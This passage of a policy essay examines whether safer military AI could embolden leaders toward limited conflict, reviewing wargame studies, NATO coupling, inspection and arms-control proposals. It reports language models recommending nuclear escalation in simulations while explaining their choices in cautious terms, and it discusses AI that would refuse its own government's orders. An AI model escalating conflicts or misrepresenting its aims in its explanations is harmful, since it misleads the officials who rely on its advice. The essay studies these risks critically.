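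Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games, and accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action, either a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign. The same accident would have done less damage if GPT-5.2 had chosen a diplomatic protest instead. Making accidents rarer therefore helps less if it encourages states to act closer to the point of all-out war.

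No humans played, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. The instructions in some games also encouraged aggression, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation, and asked every question five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

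GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because Payne's study counts games, while the other counts single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Even if each side had only a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, at least one side would use them in about 48 percent of games. The rest of the gap may come from the hostile rival, the deadlines, and the wider choice of actions. A low rate of nuclear recommendations in single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe throughout a crisis.

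The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs of the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time in the escalation scenarios, and 24 percent of the questions produced both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be strategically appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The study had no human answers for comparison.

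The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This inconsistency should worry a commander who wants predictable advice.

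*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison with people, gave six models the same briefings and choices as graduate students in four training exercises, three of which concerned international tensions. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, and Gemini and Claude shifted the most. The students also escalated, but more moderately.

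The models' explanations nevertheless emphasized stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An officer who judged the advice by its tone might think it more cautious than it was. But the comparison is limited, because a single group of students played each country. Another group's choices might have differed from the first group's as much as the models' did. Solopova and colleagues also tested students, whose choices may differ from those of experienced officials.

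These simulations show that language models can escalate conflicts and that testing conditions strongly affect how dangerous the models appear. They are weaker evidence about drones or warning systems that use other kinds of AI. They also don't test the central claim that dependable AI makes leaders bolder. Testing that would require human leaders to decide whether to start a conflict after learning how dependable their AI was.

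### When two safe systems meet

A system can pass every test when tested alone and still contribute to escalation, because in a crisis its inputs include the actions of the rival's system. Suppose two AI advisers each recommend responding with 10 percent more force than the other side last used. If leaders follow the advice, the force used after 25 exchanges will be more than ten times what it was at the start, even though each recommendation might look like a reasonable margin of safety by itself. If both systems recommended 10 percent less, the force would fall to about 7 percent of the original level.

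Neither developer can tell from one system alone whether a conflict will escalate or fade. If one system recommends 20 percent more force than it faces and the other recommends 10 percent less, the conflict will escalate steadily, because 1.2 × 0.9 is greater than 1. If the other recommends 20 percent less, the conflict will fade. Speed also matters, since 25 exchanges take nearly a month at one a day but less than half an hour at one a minute.

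In Payne's alliance scenario, when GPT-5.2 played both sides, neither went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. When it played against Claude, the game reached nuclear use within 19 turns. GPT-5.2 never went that high itself, but its restraint did not keep the crisis from turning nuclear. Each result comes from a single game, so a repeat might have gone differently.

A rival can also misread a system that works perfectly. In Johnson's other Taiwan story, an American bomber carries out a limited conventional strike on a Chinese naval base as planned. The base also houses China's nuclear submarines, so Beijing concludes that the United States is trying to destroy its ability to retaliate, and the conflict escalates.

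Better engineering also makes it harder to explain away a mistake. If a drone with a poor record crosses a border, a rival may believe the explanation that it malfunctioned. That explanation sounds like a lie when the drone is known to be reliable. Accidents would be rarer, but each one might be more dangerous because the rival would assume that it was deliberate.

In all of these cases, the escalation would be inadvertent, even though leaders could have approved every step and the machines carried out every order. Safe and controllable AI, as defined here, does not rule this out. Preventing it would require testing how rival systems respond to one another, but neither military is likely to give the other a copy of its system to test.

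### The case that AI restrains escalation

Horowitz also presents the opposing case. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have strong reasons to test AI carefully and keep it away from irreversible decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A dependable machine might also prevent some of the deadly mistakes that tired, angry or badly trained people make.

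AI could also give leaders more time to check whether a warning is real by detecting missile launches sooner. If it can tell a launch from a reflection or a faulty sensor, it may stop some false alarms from reaching them. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. People often cite this as a reason to keep humans in charge, but it is also a reason to want better warning software, since another officer might believe a false alarm.

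The benefit of using AI to filter alarms depends on whether officers keep checking them. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 80 percent of them, so two reach the country's leaders. The table shows what might happen after the military adds the AI filter, assuming people and software make unrelated mistakes.

| Filtering system | False alarms that reach leaders |
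|---|---|
| Officers alone | 2 |
| AI catches 90%, and officers keep checking | 0.2 |
| AI catches 90%, and officers stop checking | 1 |
| AI catches 70%, and officers stop checking | 3 |

Good AI helps even if officers become complacent, although the country then loses nearly half of the possible gain. Mediocre AI that officers trust completely leaves the country worse off than before. Engineers would also struggle to tell which kind they had built. As Horowitz points out, there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks for the software to learn from, so they would have to rely on simulated ones.

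Militaries may also use the time they save to fight faster. Kahn and colleagues report that a team of twenty using the US military's Maven targeting software matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, helping American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. A government could instead use the time saved to check each target more carefully.

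## What could states do without making AI less safe?

If danger deters aggression, a government that fears aggression more than accidents might want to keep some of the danger. NATO deliberately kept some danger during the Cold War, but without making its weapons unreliable.

### How NATO kept the danger

Under flexible response, the strategy NATO adopted in 1967, the alliance would first meet a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. If they were losing, it would deliberately escalate by using some nuclear weapons. As a last resort, the United States would attack the Soviet Union itself with long-range nuclear forces. Strategists called this connection between a war in Europe and the American arsenal "coupling." To strengthen it, NATO kept thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, some so close to the front that an advancing army might have overrun them. It also refused to promise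 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Many European governments were wary of relying on conventional defense alone, partly because of the cost and partly because they feared that if NATO's armies could defend Europe without nuclear weapons, the superpowers might think they could confine a war to Europe. Coupling was a large-scale version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since nobody could be sure where the fighting would stop. Denis Healey, a British defense secretary in the 1960s, later joked that it took only 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

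NATO's policy was frightening because of what people might do, or fail to control, after an invasion began, so it was compatible with safe weapons. NATO did not want a bomb to go off by mistake, and the United States was fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe during the same decade.

### Could unreliable AI do the same?

A threat works only if the rival can avoid the danger by holding back. Deterrence therefore requires credible restraint toward an opponent that cooperates as well as a credible threat against one that does not, a point that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) attributes to Schelling. Coupling met this condition because most of the added danger would arise only if the Soviet Union attacked. A faulty patrol drone, however, might open fire when the rival has done nothing.

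The invented figures below show the yearly risk of catastrophe under four policies.

| Policy | Risk if the rival holds back | Risk if the rival attacks | Risk added by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable forces, no coupling | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Reliable forces, coupling | 0.1% | 5% | 4.9 points |
| Faulty drones always on patrol | 2.1% | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Faulty drones sent out only after an attack | 0.1% | 3% | 2.9 points |

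Faulty drones on constant patrol make everyone less safe without giving the rival any new reason to hold back. A state could restore some deterrence by storing them until it is attacked, but its commanders would then have to fight with their worst equipment.

The rival would also have to know about the fault. According to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), outsiders cannot directly observe an autonomous system's programming. A government could announce that its drones tend to misfire, but a government with reliable drones could make the same claim. Letting the rival examine the software would be more convincing, but the rival might learn how to exploit the fault. A real accident would also be convincing, but it would cause the harm that the policy was only supposed to threaten.

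The danger would be hard to limit. Schelling's imaginary roulette wheel had known odds, whereas AI systems can perform well in tests and then fail badly when conditions change. Drones in a fleet also tend to run the same software. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 0.1 percent chance per day of firing without orders. If the failures are independent, the daily chance that at least one drone fires is about 9.5 percent, and usually only one will. If the failures all come from a shared flaw, the daily chance that all 100 fire at once is 0.1 percent. The average number of misfires is the same in both cases, but a government could apologize for a single misfire far more easily than for 100 at once.

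The people who would suffer from an accident may have had no say in the policy. Coupling put West Germans in particular danger, because their country would have been the main battlefield, but their elected government belonged to the alliance and helped shape its strategy. A misfiring patrol drone might kill foreign fishing crews, airline passengers or its owner's sailors. An ally that hosted the drones might face retaliation for a shot that nobody ordered, which would give it a strong reason to have them removed.

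States can also use reliable machines to make threats. CNAS suggests that a country could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires at them, but will never fire first. A rival could avoid the danger by not shooting, and could see over time whether the ships followed the rule. The ships would still be safe and controllable as defined here, because leaders would have authorized the response in advance. But the rule would not stop a rival from ramming or blocking the ships, and it would be dangerous if they mistook something else for an attack.

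### What an inspector cannot confirm

Suppose a small country keeps forty marines on an island that its larger neighbor also claims. A ship resupplies them every two weeks. The neighbor has sixty uncrewed patrol boats and invites a foreign inspector to test them. In 1,000 trials, some with jammed radio links, every boat stays in its assigned area, carries out its orders, turns back when recalled, and holds fire unless it receives a verified command. If the trials resemble real conditions, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent.

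The small country can worry less about an accidental clash, but it still has reason to fear a blockade. Boats that can hold their positions for weeks, never fire by mistake and withdraw on command would be ideal for blockading the island. The neighbor's ministers may have rejected a blockade before because a stray shot could start a war, and the inspection has given them evidence that a stray shot is unlikely. Even if the inspector's findings are correct, the yearly chance of a blockade could rise from 10 to 20 percent while the chance of an accidental clash falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. The marines would then be less likely to be shot by mistake but twice as likely to be cut off.

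The small country learns little about its neighbor's intentions from the test, because peaceful and aggressive governments both want boats that work. Suppose the small country thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its neighbor is aggressive. If both kinds of government would pass the test 90 percent of the time, a pass leaves that estimate at 30 percent. If a peaceful government would pass only 60 percent of the time, because it had less reason to perfect its boats, a pass should raise the estimate to about 39 percent.

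A real inspection would also be more difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. They measured the neutrons from the warheads, which gave off different patterns. No comparable physical measurement exists for AI, and methods for examining a neural network's internal workings do not yet give conclusive results.

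In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a processor to AI chips that could make verifiable claims about what the chips have done and will do. Rival blocs could each build one of two processors and require the outputs to match, so neither would have to trust the other's work. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they sampled one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but less than a 10 percent chance if only 100 were.

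Such chips might eventually prove that the patrol boats still run the software the inspector tested, but they could not show what orders the government will give next year. The missile treaty largely avoided this problem by banning a type of weapon regardless of how its owner intended to use it. Similarly, the two countries could agree to keep all patrol boats at least twenty miles from the island.

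### Measures aimed at limited conflict

To keep the safety gain without making leaders bolder, a state has to stop them from believing that safer AI makes escalation less likely, or stop that belief from leading them to use limited force.

**Defenses that deny gains** discourage a state from using force even when it feels safe. If the marines store six months of food, a blockade that might have worked in three weeks becomes a long and conspicuous operation. In the earlier example of a leader weighing a limited operation, success was worth 20, and safer AI cut the combined costs and expected losses to 7. To deter the leader again, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success from 50 percent to below 35 percent. India took a step of this kind after the Kargil War, when it began keeping troops in mountain posts that it had previously left empty in winter.

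Denial can work even against leaders who trust their AI too much, because it reduces what they expect to gain. But a determined aggressor may choose a less protected target or use more force. Some defenses can also frighten the other side. Stored food threatens nobody, but a state could later use its defensive patrol boats to blockade someone else's island.

**Agreed limits on targets and areas** break the same link by ruling out some uses of force. CNAS suggests keeping autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarized zones, airline routes and overlapping territorial claims. Dependable AI makes these limits easier to keep. As Patell and Guest point out, a machine that must stay out of an area only has to detect its own location, which is much simpler than determining whether its country is under attack. The rival can also see whether the machine enters the area. But the most dangerous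 areas are usually the disputed ones, and governments may fear that withdrawing from them would weaken their claims.

Limits on how forces fight may make fighting seem less risky. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discouraged the use of firearms along the disputed border between China and India. CNAS thinks these norms probably reduced deaths in the clashes of 2020. In June of that year, soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 died. The norms against guns may have made a brawl seem safe enough to risk, which would be a small-scale example of the stability–instability paradox. Rules that keep forces apart avoid this problem because they do not make fighting seem safer.

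**Crisis hotlines** reduce the chance that a conflict will escalate after it begins, but they do not break any link leading to the first use of force. The United States and the Soviet Union hoped to reduce the risk of escalation when they agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If leaders count on a hotline to contain a crisis, they may even become more confident that escalation is unlikely. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

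**An Autonomous Incidents Agreement** would combine several of these measures. Horowitz proposes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to help countries share information about military systems that use machine learning. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, and barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships. It also established signals between ships and provided for regular consultations.

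CNAS outlined a version for autonomous systems that would not have to be legally binding. It would add rules for encounters at sea and in the air, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline. Rules against harassment would break the link to limited force by banning some of the methods states use. Sharing information would work more like a hotline, reducing misunderstandings after boats had already met.

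Dependable AI could make these rules more effective, because violations would be harder to blame on malfunctions. But rules cannot stop a government that has decided to break them. In 1988, sixteen years after the original agreement, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Air and naval incidents between the United States and China have also continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Rules can also become impractical as technology changes. The old law on capturing merchant ships required submarines in the First World War to surface before attacking, which exposed them to gunfire, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

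### Can a powerful state limit its own conduct?

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about a much larger threat than a blockade. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if the United States gained AI powerful enough to let it dominate every other country. Rivals that feared for their survival might attack first to prevent this. To reassure them, the United States would have to convince them beforehand that it would not use its advantage to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest call such threats "trampling."

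Two things make such a promise hard to believe. A penalty that seems severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change existing leaders. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, which are actions whose cost is meant to make a promise believable.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive state? |
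|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a foreign base | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if it stands to lose more than it would gain |

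Sunk and installment costs fail to signal peaceful intent because an aggressive state would also incur them to avoid being attacked before it was ready. In the model, a pledge can restrain both peaceful and aggressive governments if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, V. Ordinary damage to a country's reputation is far too small a penalty when the gain is world domination.

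Patell and Guest do not apply their model to limited conflict, where it gives mixed results. An island is worth much less than world domination, and other countries would still be able to punish whoever seized it, so a realistic penalty might be large enough to outweigh the gain. For example, a state could keep valuable AI chips in a third country, which could seize them if the state broke its promise. But gray-zone operations are often deniable. If other states can identify the culprit with probability d, the penalty m and the gain V must satisfy d × m ≥ V. If d is 20 percent, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain.

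Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. One version is AI that refuses to help with it even when its operator asks. This conflicts with part of the definition of safe and controllable military AI, because a boat that refuses its own government's order to blockade an island does not obey its command. Locks on nuclear weapons do not solve the problem either, because they can stop a rogue officer but not a government that has the codes.

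A fixed geographic limit might be an acceptable compromise if neither government could remove it alone. But the rival would still have to be sure there was no secret fleet that lacked the limit. Patell and Guest also warn that making an AI system's behavior permanent could prevent engineers from correcting dangerous mistakes.

A government could also make it harder for its own leaders to use force. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress a larger role, but they show how easily a law's wording could leave out AI-enabled operations. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and end sooner. The same gap could exempt a short drone raid, so a law meant to restrain limited conflict would have to cover uncrewed operations explicitly.

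Patell and Guest make a reasonable case that partial reassurance could help, since rivals may doubt that AI domination is possible and may need only a little more confidence to hold back. It would do less to prevent limited conflict. A promise to respect another country's survival would still permit sabotage, harassment and seizing an island. If both sides believed the promise, they might see these smaller acts as safer, much as the paradox predicts for a secure nuclear balance.

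### What governments have promised

None of the main international commitments on military AI would clearly forbid the blockade of the island.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Sixty countries had endorsed it by the time Horowitz described it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding. Its measures include testing, oversight by senior officials, and the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures would make the patrol boats safer but would not limit how many a government could send or what it could use them to achieve.

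In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover conventional forces or provide for inspections. CNAS had argued earlier that cheating on this kind of commitment would matter relatively little, since most states would make it only if it already matched their launch procedures. But a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may feel more pressure to strike first if it gives up automatic retaliation.

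Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the understanding more narrowly, as covering major military strikes, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The narrower version would leave out most gray-zone operations, and even Bessent's version would allow a blockade that a human had ordered.

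The United Nations talks in Geneva also ended in November 2026. Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding, and no new rules are in force yet.

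The talks concern weapons that can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Any resulting rules would probably not cover boats that only block a supply ship under the direction of human officers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating outside the convention.
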